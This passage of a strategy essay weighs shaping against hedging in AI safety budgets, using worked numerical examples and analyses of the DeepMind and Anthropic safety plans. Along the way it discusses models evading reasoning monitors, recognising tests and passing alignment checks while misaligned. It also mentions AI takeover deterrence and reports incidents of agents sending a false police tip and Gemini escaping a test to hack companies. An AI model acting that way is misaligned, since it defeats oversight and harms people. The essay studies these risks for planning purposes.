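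Constant returns in absolute terms make splitting even worse. Suppose each unit of shaping removes 5 percentage points of probability and each unit of hedging removes 8 points of damage. Spending everything on shaping leaves a 10 percent chance of losing 100, for an expected loss of 10. Spending everything on hedging leaves a 60 percent chance of losing 20, for an expected loss of 12. An even split leaves a 35 percent chance of losing 60, for an expected loss of 21. Splitting does worse because a fixed reduction is a larger share of a smaller total. The first unit of shaping removes a twelfth of the probability, while the last, from 15 to 10 percent, removes a third of what is left.

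The best answers lie at the two ends, so a planner who made a few small adjustments to the even split might miss them. Mathematicians call such a problem non-convex. Chong shows that it can arise even when each kind of action gets steadily more expensive, because the loss depends on the probability multiplied by the damage.

Some safety work may well have returns like these. A ban on opaque architectures may do little until the last major developer joins, and a half-finished translator for a model's internal states may be useless. Planners can deal with this by comparing whole packages of actions instead of moving one dollar at a time between them.

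The way an organization states its goal can also rule out a mixture of shaping and hedging. Suppose it cares only whether the chance of a loss is below 5 percent. Financial firms use a measure of this kind, called Value-at-Risk. Chong proves that the best plan under this measure is to do nothing, to shape until the probability just meets the limit, or to hedge without shaping. A mixture is never best because shaping helps only if it brings the probability down to the limit, and hedging then adds nothing.

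Such a goal is a poor fit for AI safety because a 4 percent chance of disaster would count as zero, however bad the disaster was. Chong's other measure averages the losses over the worst cases, so it depends on both the probability and the damage, and the best plan can include both shaping and hedging. This measure equals the expected loss when its level of caution is set to zero.

### How caution changes the split

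A 10 percent chance of losing 100 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10, but a risk-averse planner prefers the certain loss. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that greater risk aversion raises spending on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but may raise or lower spending on self-protection, which reduces its probability.

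*The economics of self-protection* (Peter 2024) gives an example that helps explain this. Someone has 200 and faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100. They can pay 30 to cut this chance to 35 percent. Paying reduces their expected loss by 30, so their average result is the same either way, and the variance is also unchanged. But the worst result falls from 100 to 70, because they can pay the 30 and still lose the 100. People who particularly dislike very bad outcomes will turn the offer down.

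If the same 30 instead bought self-insurance that cut the loss from 100 to about 54, it would also save 30 on average. The worst outcome would then leave the person with about 116 instead of 100, and every risk-averse person would accept. Shaping and hedging differ in the same way.

Later economists partly solved the puzzle. Peter reports that greater risk aversion does raise self-protection if the chance of a loss is small enough, and *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* (Hofmann and Peter, 2016) finds the same when people can also save. The result is hard to apply because what counts as small enough depends on people's preferences. Still, it suggests that a cautious planner has less reason to shape a premise that is already likely to fail.

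If the budget is fixed, as in the 10-unit example, the planner spends the same amount whatever happens, so caution favors hedging. Suppose a loss twice as large counts as four times as bad. The planner then minimizes p × D² instead of p × D, which doubles the weight on proportional cuts in damage. The best split moves from 4 units for shaping and 6 for hedging to about 1.3 and 8.7. The damage from failure falls from 25 to about 19, while the expected loss rises from 7.5 to 8.4.

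Risk-averse managers of invasive species often seem to do too little to keep new species out, according to an article in *Choices* (2006) that cites work by Finnoff and colleagues. Prevention is a gamble because inspectors can't catch everything or always tell which arrivals are harmful, whereas controlling a known invader is less risky. *Take a risk* (2007), by Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues, examines this choice. A safety organization could make the same mistake if its managers avoided shaping because they didn't want to be responsible for a failed campaign.

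### Defense in depth

Some people argue for spreading effort more widely as a matter of principle. The best-developed version is by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They distinguish three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is

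p = c × g × e

where c is the probability of a catastrophe, g the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If the premise is "there will be no catastrophe", prevention is shaping, and advance work on the other two layers is hedging.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking how many times a budget could halve each of the three probabilities, because halving any one of them halves the risk of extinction. This is a more convenient form of the last-dollar rule. In the 10-unit example, the first three halvings of the damage cost 2, 4 and 8 units, and the first two halvings of the probability cost 4 and 8. The three cheapest halvings cost 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 units and reduce the expected loss from 60 to 7.5, which is the same best split as before.

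They conclude that a large enough budget should strengthen all three layers, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. A small budget may be better spent on a single layer. In the example, the first 2 units should likewise all go to hedging before the planner starts shaping. A third layer that would take 6 units to halve should get nothing until the budget passes 6 units. With a budget of 10 units, it should get about 1.3, which reduces the expected loss only from 7.5 to 7.3.

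They make an exception for layers that are almost certain to fail. A large asteroid strike would immediately be a global catastrophe, so money for response would probably achieve little. It would be better to scan the sky and secure food supplies. For AI, they consider a system that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Society might not see this coming and would have few chances to respond. Resilience would be less reliable too, since a deliberate opponent can anticipate the survivors' plans. They don't estimate how much each layer could be improved in this case, so the argument for depth doesn't determine how to divide money between them.

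Their formula also counts only extinction. Stronger prevention would also protect people from smaller catastrophes, while a shelter built for the end of civilization would not help with most of them. Anyone who cares about these too should give prevention a larger share than the formula implies.

### Damage that hedging can't reduce

Hedging has limits too. Nobody can recall published model weights, and no preparation helps people who have already died. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units of damage would occur however well the organization had prepared, so that

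D(h) = 40 + 60/(1 + h/2)

With the original probability formula, the best split is now about 7.5 units of shaping and 2.5 of hedging. Its expected loss is 13.9, compared with 16.5 for the old split and 30 for putting the whole budget into hedging.

When some damage is irreversible, it can be best to spend the whole budget on one option. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a defender who divides a fixed budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. Detection reduces the reversible harm, but it also drives attackers towards the core of the system, where the harm is irreversible. If the attackers are capable enough, the best amount to spend on detection is zero. This theorem shows how a protective measure can backfire by redirecting an opponent, but it applies to a simplified system and doesn't establish that real banks should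 stop looking for attacks.

### When the two sides affect each other

The formula p(s) × D(h) assumes that shaping does not affect the damage and hedging does not affect the probability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they also ignore such interactions, and give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment.

Shaping can make the remaining failures worse on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if a measure mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes, the remaining ones may be harder to recover from, even though the total risk has fallen. Suppose the 60 percent chance of failure consists of a 45 percent chance of a mild failure with a loss of 50 and a 15 percent chance of a severe one with a loss of 250. The expected loss is 60, as before. Shaping that prevents two thirds of the mild failures halves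 the total probability of failure, but the expected loss falls only to 45, because the average loss per failure rises from 100 to 150. A planner who assumed that the expected loss would also halve would predict a reduction of 30, twice the actual reduction of 15.

Hedging may also make failure less likely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that resilient food, medicine and power supplies could deter a hostile AI by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. This is plausible for an AI that plans carefully and could lose a great deal if a takeover failed. The argument wouldn't apply to failures that nobody intends, such as reasoning traces becoming less informative as models improve.

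Hedging can reduce shaping for financial as well as psychological reasons. Before any hedging, cutting the probability of failure by 10 percentage points reduces expected loss by 10 units. After 6 units of hedging, the same cut reduces it by only 2.5. An organization that has hedged well and could spend its money on something else may reasonably decide to shape less. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker describe a similar effect in ordinary insurance, which they say usually discourages self-protection if the insurer can't observe how careful its customers are, because it narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes.

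Costs can interact too. Chong observes that prevention and recovery interfere with each other if they compete for the same staff, but become cheaper together if they share setup costs. Both could happen in AI safety. The few researchers who understand reasoning traces can't defend them and build replacements at the same time. But a collection of traces with planted sabotage can be used both to measure monitorability and to test a substitute, so an organization that has paid for one use spends less on the other.

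### Which guesses matter most

Every number in these examples is made up, and real planners would have to guess too. They can find out which guesses matter most by changing one at a time. The last column of the table shows the result if the planner doesn't notice the change and keeps spending 4 units on shaping and 6 on hedging.

| Change to the example | Best shaping and hedging | Expected loss at the best split | Expected loss at 4 and 6 |
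|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Starting probability is 6%, not 60% | 4 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shaping works twice as fast | 5 and 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Shaping works half as fast | 2 and 8 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Hedging works half as fast | 5 and 5 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| A third of the probability is out of reach | 1.9 and 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Two thirds of the probability is out of reach | 0 and 10 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
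| 40% of the damage is out of reach | 7.5 and 2.5 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| Each unit of hedging adds 5% to the probability of failure | 5.3 and 4.7 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

(For "twice as fast", shaping needs 2 units instead of 4 to halve the probability. The 5 percent in the last row is a share of what the probability would have been without hedging, so 6 units of hedging raise it by 30 percent.)

Misjudging how well shaping or hedging works by a factor of two makes the old split at most about 4 percent worse than the best one, and a moderate interaction between the two adds less than 3 percent. Overlooking a part of the problem that money can't affect is more serious. The old split is 25 percent worse than the best if money can't affect two thirds of the probability, and 19 percent worse if it can't affect 40 percent of the damage.

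The shape of the returns can matter even more, since with constant absolute returns an even split was about twice as bad as either extreme. An organization with limited time for analysis should therefore start by asking which routes to failure no one can block, which losses would happen despite any preparation, and whether shaping or hedging needs a minimum investment before it achieves anything. Debate about the exact probability of failure can wait until someone has to set the total budget or choose between this premise and another.

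Planners also need to know how much other people have already spent, because the rule applies to everyone's combined effort. Suppose others have put 6 units into shaping and nothing into hedging, and a new funder has 4 units. The funder should put all 4 into hedging, which brings the expected loss to 8.0. If the funder ignored the others' spending and divided the 4 units 40–60, the expected loss would be 9.4.

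Some evidence suggests that hedging against AI risks is underfunded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that known investments in resilience are limited relative to the potential scale of the risks, partly because AI developers would bear only some of the costs of a failure. If so, some of the cheapest ways to reduce damage may still be available. But the report compares investment with the size of the risks, and shaping may be underfunded by that measure too. A funder would need to compare what the next dollar would achieve in hedging and in shaping.

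## Which organizations should shape and which should hedge

Developers, governments, campaigners and funders control different things, so a dollar may do more for shaping in one organization and more for hedging in another. The budget rule leaves out these differences because it assumes that one planner controls everything the money could affect.

### Who can do what

A developer has the most direct control over whether its models' reasoning stays readable, because it decides how to train them. Its main constraint is competition. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, indicated how far his company will go alone. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that he wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) includes a passage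 in which Amodei says 14 days is still enough to stop a new model from immediately improving the next one. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

OpenAI called for shared rules the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants developers to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The first shared check would be on monitorability, but the company hasn't said where the threshold would be or how a model would pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI wants common rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

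Some readers were cynical. InfoQ quotes one who suspected both companies of wanting protection from Google, open models and Chinese competitors. That may be partly right, and it is a good reason for someone other than the two companies to set the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

A government can set rules for every developer in its jurisdiction, so developers that slow down need not fear losing ground to domestic rivals, though they may still fear foreign ones. In July, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down AI, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These workers wanted outside help even though their employers have the most direct control over AI development.

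An advocacy group can't train a model or pass a law, so it can only persuade those who can. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal will have an effect only if officials adopt it.

A research funder has little influence over how companies build their models, but it can fund hedges that no company would. A developer that paid for alignment theory would bear the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. It also has little reason to fund safety research on a kind of AI it doesn't plan to build.

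### How the cost of shaping affects who should act

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo want developers to improve tests of how well models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results, governments to build ways of verifying compliance with future rules, and outside researchers to find ways of monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures in case the current ones don't last. They think all three steps make sense however large the monitorability tax is (the cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable).

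The size of the tax does affect what else is needed. Let c be the tax, b the developer's own benefit from readable reasoning, and B the benefit to everyone, including the developer. There are three cases:

- If c is less than b, the developer should keep its reasoning readable even if nobody else does.
- If c is between b and B, keeping it readable is worthwhile for society but not for the developer, so it needs an agreement or a law.
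- If c is greater than B, even a government should let readable reasoning go, and only hedging is left.

Suppose b is $1 billion a year and B is $10 billion. A tax of $500 million needs only good management, a tax of $4 billion needs a rule, and a tax of $20 billion isn't worth paying.

Nobody knows which case applies, since estimates of the computing power looped transformers save range from 7 to 90 percent. One of the three co-authors later wrote, in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, that they had become undecided about the whole effort. They still guessed that readable reasoning was worth preserving, but saw a real risk that the effort would backfire. They asked technical researchers to find out how large the efficiency gains from opaque reasoning would be, and to reduce the computing power that readable reasoning needs. Reducing it is an attractive shaping action for outsiders,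 because it could turn the second case into the first, where developers need no persuading.

### Governments can hedge too

Governments can hedge by building the capacity to regulate before they know what to regulate. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that they avoid overregulating for now while they hire experts, protect whistleblowers, gather information about leading models and write rules that take effect only if a specified trigger occurs. Under RAND's decision tree, governments would also start now, because this capacity takes years to build.

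Some of these measures require very little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also show why rules need to be easy to update. A vetoed California bill from 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

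They go too far when they say that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such preparation. They argue that so much is at stake that even a 5 percent chance of a useful result would justify it. But the same argument would justify nearly any safety measure, so it can't help a government choose between them. Political capital is especially limited, and a legislature that spends it on whistleblower protection may have less left for a rule on architectures.

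### Why no organization should copy the field's balance

Suppose a policy group could complete four shaping projects a year or one hedging project, while a research laboratory could complete one shaping project or four hedging projects. If both divided their time evenly, they would together complete 2.5 projects of each kind. If each did only what it was better at, they would complete four of each. The field has an even balance of shaping and hedging either way, but it completes 60 percent more projects when each organization specializes.

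An organization that wants to correct the field's balance should consider what others are doing, what it does unusually well, and how others will react to its choices. If a funder gives $10 million to a popular program and other funders respond by moving $6 million elsewhere, the program gains only $4 million, and the funder has in effect given the other $6 million to whatever those funders chose.

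Organizations can also overcorrect. If ten funders each notice that research on internal states is short by $10 million, and each fills the gap without telling the others, that research will receive $90 million more than it needs. Publishing plans before committing the money would prevent most of this overfunding.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, ran into a related problem when it tried to plan for the whole field. Its staff broke about five major risks into about 25 scenarios and 125 steps, with potentially thousands of interventions. This tended to produce many small fixes with no clear priorities. A short list of milestones, such as making advanced AI controllable and getting developers to deploy only controlled systems, worked better because different groups could each take responsibility for one. But the milestones overlapped more than the staff had expected.

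BlueDot also suggests collecting the best arguments that AI will go well and then working to make them true, which is a good way to find shaping actions.

Specialization can leave no one responsible for important work. Measurement is the work most likely to be neglected, since an organization that builds hedges or campaigns for rules can easily assume that someone else is watching the signposts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" companies is premature, because companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could check, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught their models to do well on alignment tests. Someone outside the companies has to work out what safety claims companies should make.

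### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose

Google DeepMind is unusually open about the premises behind its safety plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) focus on models that learn as today's do, so the plan depends on the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, continuing. They see nothing in that paradigm that would stop AI at the human level. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and progress could plausibly then accelerate as AI automates research. They also expect capabilities to rise without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort rise gradually.

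Given these premises, they take what they call an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company could put the safeguards in place quickly if it had to. They mostly choose measures that fit easily into today's training. More theoretical approaches might offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time. They leave risks specific to superintelligence for later work.

Tailoring safeguards to current designs is a sensible choice for Google DeepMind because it controls its own training process and would know about a change of architecture long before the public. A funder that copied this plan would only add to the bet the company is already making on those designs. It would do more good by supporting the slower theoretical work that the company passed over.

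The premise about large jumps has held up less well than it first seems. Astra's sudden improvement at unwritten reasoning doesn't clearly contradict it, because the premise concerns general capabilities. But a company could lose a safeguard within one generation of models even if general capabilities rise smoothly. A developer that relies on this premise should check each safeguard separately for jumps that could undermine it.

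The plan's hedge against failed training is to limit the harm with monitoring and access controls.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* puts even more weight on catching failures. Anthropic would train a model by current methods, then run about half a dozen largely independent checks for misalignment, such as examining the model's internals, testing its behavior under pressure and monitoring it after release. If a check found a problem, the company would look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again.

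Anthropic admits that this approach largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. It is betting that some known technique would reveal any misalignment bad enough to cause unrecoverable harm, at least in models around the level of human experts, and that theory won't be ready in time to help.

Repeated attempts create a problem of their own, because the company might eventually produce a model that is misaligned but passes. Suppose each attempt produces a misaligned model with probability m, the checks miss a misaligned model with probability e, and an aligned model always passes. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

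m × e / (m × e + 1 − m)

If the checks miss 1 percent of misaligned models and half of all attempts are misaligned, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1 percent, and the company needs about two attempts on average. If 99 percent of attempts are misaligned, the same checks leave a chance of about 50 percent, and the company needs about 50 attempts. A long run of failures is therefore a warning sign, and a company should decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow before it changes its approach. Anthropic thinks that excellent versions of every check might hold up for thousands of rounds, but that a company with only two or three checks could be fooled after a few.

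The checks also rely on some of the same assumptions. One reason Anthropic gave for confidence was that, if trends in model design continued, a deceptive model wouldn't be able to do much more unwritten reasoning than the models of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 suggest that this reason is getting weaker. A model that can plan more without writing may be better at recognizing tests and at keeping its plans out of its written reasoning, so several checks could get weaker together.

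Anthropic's plan also depends on competitors and regulators leaving developers enough time to make their models safe, which the company can't guarantee by itself. Amodei's proposed compulsory waiting period would help give developers that time, so the company is both shaping and hedging, but governments control whether the waiting period happens.

### Four rival strategies

These choices reflect a disagreement about how to plan when a premise may fail. People who favor basing plans on the most likely world, and revising them when it changes, can point to the field's poor record of prediction. Korbak and colleagues recall that seven years before their paper on reasoning traces, many people in AI safety expected advanced AI to consist of opaque agents trained by reinforcement learning. It was lucky that models that reasoned in readable text came instead. Someone who spent those years planning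 in detail for several imagined designs might have missed the one that arrived, whereas someone who worked on the best current models could have switched as soon as reasoning models appeared. The example supports revising quickly more than trusting the most likely world, since many of those people thought opaque agents were the most likely outcome.

The argument for **defending a premise while it can be saved** is that there may be no equally good alternative. Korbak and colleagues hope that more years of readable reasoning will let researchers study capable models and practice safety techniques while the problem is easier. In a November *Lawfare* article, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter called for AI to stay open to scrutiny because unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to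 a real police department, and the escape of Google's Gemini from a test, after which it hacked several companies.

These cases support the argument better than a general appeal to caution would. A victim who wants compensation, or a regulator who wants to prevent a repeat, needs to know what the agents were trying to do. A company that gives up readable reasoning for a better product profits from a choice that deprives other people of this evidence. That is a good reason for a government to set a rule rather than leave the decision to each company. The argument doesn't require reasoning traces to stay readable forever, but it is weaker when they gradually become less readable as pretraining improves. A rule might instead require companies to show that outsiders can still investigate their models, by whatever method.

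People who would **spread their effort across worlds** think neither prediction nor control is reliable enough to depend on. Examples include the breadth-first argument for safety plans and Winter and Bullock's advice to governments. Spreading effort works badly when each project needs a large team before it produces anything.

The remaining strategy is to **concentrate on worlds where success is still possible**, even if they are unlikely. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026) defends this strategy. Its author thinks the most likely outcome may be a disastrous AI race that they can do little about, and that "for some things, there is no umbrella", so they look for value in the minority of worlds where people survive. For example, they and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares because they expected the shares to be worthless in most worlds where they would be alive in 2040 to spend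 the money.

The essay distinguishes hedging from changing the odds, much as RAND does, and its author also protests against the AI race. In RAND's terms, selling the shares hedges against a pessimistic premise failing, but it doesn't make survival more likely. A safety organization can use the same reasoning to choose work that does make survival more likely. For each possible world, it multiplies the world's probability by how much its work would raise the chance of success there. Suppose the work would add half a percentage point in a world with an 80 percent probability, and 10 points in a world with a 20 percent probability. Work aimed at the likely world would add 0.4 points to the overall chance of success, and work aimed at the unlikely one would add 2 points, so the organization should work on the unlikely one.

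This reasoning is easy to misuse by adding more and more convenient assumptions. If a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20 percent chance, the world it is meant for has only a 0.8 percent probability. Adding 10 points in that world adds 0.08 points overall, a fifth of what the dull work in the likely world would achieve. Planners can also be wrong about where they have influence. The essay gives a first-hand example of work on biological risks, chosen because they made up a few percentage points of the future that seemed possible to affect. They turned out to be harder to affect than hoped.

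One commenter applies the same strategy to policy in a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98 percent if the leading companies carry on as they are, and would therefore put most effort into preparing for the unlikely case in which the political will to stop them suddenly appears. But the commenter thinks Plan A would fail even then, because it doesn't forbid researchers to share more efficient methods of building AI. Someone points out in reply that the plan does try to slow such progress. The dispute matters because concentrating on an unlikely case is worthwhile only if somebody has a plan that would work in it.

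| Strategy | What it assumes about control | What it assumes about warning | What it assumes about focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the likeliest world | The organization can change its own work quickly | There will be time to switch | Large, shared efforts achieve more |
| Defend the premise | Someone within reach can block the main routes to failure | Signs appear before the loss is permanent | A campaign needs a minimum effort to succeed |
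| Spread across worlds | Nobody can reliably control which world arrives | There may be little or none | Small efforts achieve a lot at first |
| Concentrate on winnable worlds | The organization has much more influence in some worlds than in others | People will recognize the opening when it comes | Half-prepared plans are nearly useless |

The right strategy depends partly on the organization. Planning for the most likely scenario suits a developer, which will be among the first to know when circumstances change. It suits outsiders much less, since they had only about two days' notice of Astra's reported design. Working to keep a premise true suits governments and groups with access to them. A large funder has enough money to spread its effort without making every project too small, while a small group usually has to concentrate its effort.

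### A five-person policy group

A policy group with five staff, some contacts in government and no laboratory, for example, can't build a translator for a model's internal states, and hiring one technical researcher wouldn't change that. It should spend most of its time on shaping and keep one person ready for a crisis, though this split is illustrative.

| Work | Share of staff time | Reason | Evidence that would change it |
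|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for compulsory disclosure about architectures and monitorability | 60% (three people) | Companies won't all disclose voluntarily, and a specific request is easier to adopt | No official or company has used the group's drafts after a year |
| Write emergency rules for the loss of readable reasoning | 20% (one person) | Governments may act suddenly after an incident and use whatever is ready | A government agency starts doing this work itself |
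| Track signposts and explain them to officials | 20% (one person) | Officials can't respond to a warning they don't understand | A better-funded evaluator publishes a reliable summary |

The group can take its main request from Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks companies to report "opaque serial depth", the depth of computation their models can perform without writing it out. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outsiders could verify them by interviewing staff, with protection for whistleblowers, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs. Redwood also wants to know how much computing power and how many researchers a company devotes to opaque architectures. These figures would be an especially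 useful signpost because they should rise before anyone releases a model with an opaque architecture.

The group should count persuasion as worth less than direct control. Suppose a rule would cut the yearly chance of losing readable reasoning from 40 to 30 percent, and the group's work makes the rule 2 percentage points more likely to pass. On average, that work lowers the yearly chance by 0.2 points. That isn't bad for perhaps $1 million a year, about 1 percent of the $100 million or more in annual philanthropic funding that BlueDot counts among the field's strengths. But if the group had only a tenth as much influence, its staff could probably do more good by joining an organization with some control.

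Evidence about the monitorability tax would matter most. If the tax proved small, the group could add a limit on depth to its request. If it proved very large, the group should move at least one of its three campaigners to work on emergency rules and limit any request to legislation.

### A large research funder

A funder with $50 million a year is large enough to change the field's balance between shaping and hedging, has no competitors, and can wait years for results. It should spend mostly on hedging, because much of the threat to readable reasoning comes from better pretraining, which its grants can't stop.

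| Work | Share of budget | Reason | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading internal states, and public collections of traces paired with those states | 35% | They are useful whether or not reasoning stays readable, and the traces may not last | Developers start paying for the same work and publishing it |
| Alignment theory and safety research for other kinds of AI | 20% | Developers favor methods that fit current training | Strong evidence that research will be automated before this work can mature |
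| Honesty training, control and incident investigation | 15% | They don't need readable reasoning, and parts are ready now | Tests show that the honesty disappears outside training |
| Cheaper readable reasoning, and grants to policy groups | 15% | A lower tax means that fewer companies need persuading | A binding rule makes shaping more likely to work, or the tax proves too large to reduce |
| Independent measurement | 10% | Nobody else may own it, and every other decision depends on it | Governments take over the testing and publish the results |
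| Reserve | 5% | New evidence may call for a grant within weeks | The funder finds that it can move other money just as fast |

This allocation puts 70 percent into hedging and 15 percent into shaping, roughly the reverse of the policy group's balance, though the two organizations could still agree on all the facts.

The share for theory is the easiest to criticize. Shah and colleagues doubt that such approaches will be ready in time, and some forecasters expect AI to replace companies' own researchers during 2027. But if every funder cut theory for these reasons, nobody would be prepared if progress slowed or the paradigm changed. A funder that became confident in the 2027 forecast should cut theory to perhaps 5 percent and move the rest to logs, simple probes and other protections it could have in place within a year.

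The funder should also avoid depending too much on developers' goodwill. Some of the 35 percent for internal-state tools should go to work on open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. If several leading developers withdrew access to their models, the funder could move perhaps 10 percentage points from these tools to behavioral tests and incident investigation. If a government guaranteed access, the funder should spend more on the tools.

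An enforceable limit on pretraining or architecture that covered all the leading developers would be the evidence most likely to justify a large move towards shaping. Someone would still have to check compliance and update the limit, and the funder could reasonably double its shaping share to 30 percent to pay for this. It should take the money from hedges that other funders already support, and keep funding the collection of paired traces until researchers have enough examples to test a translator properly.
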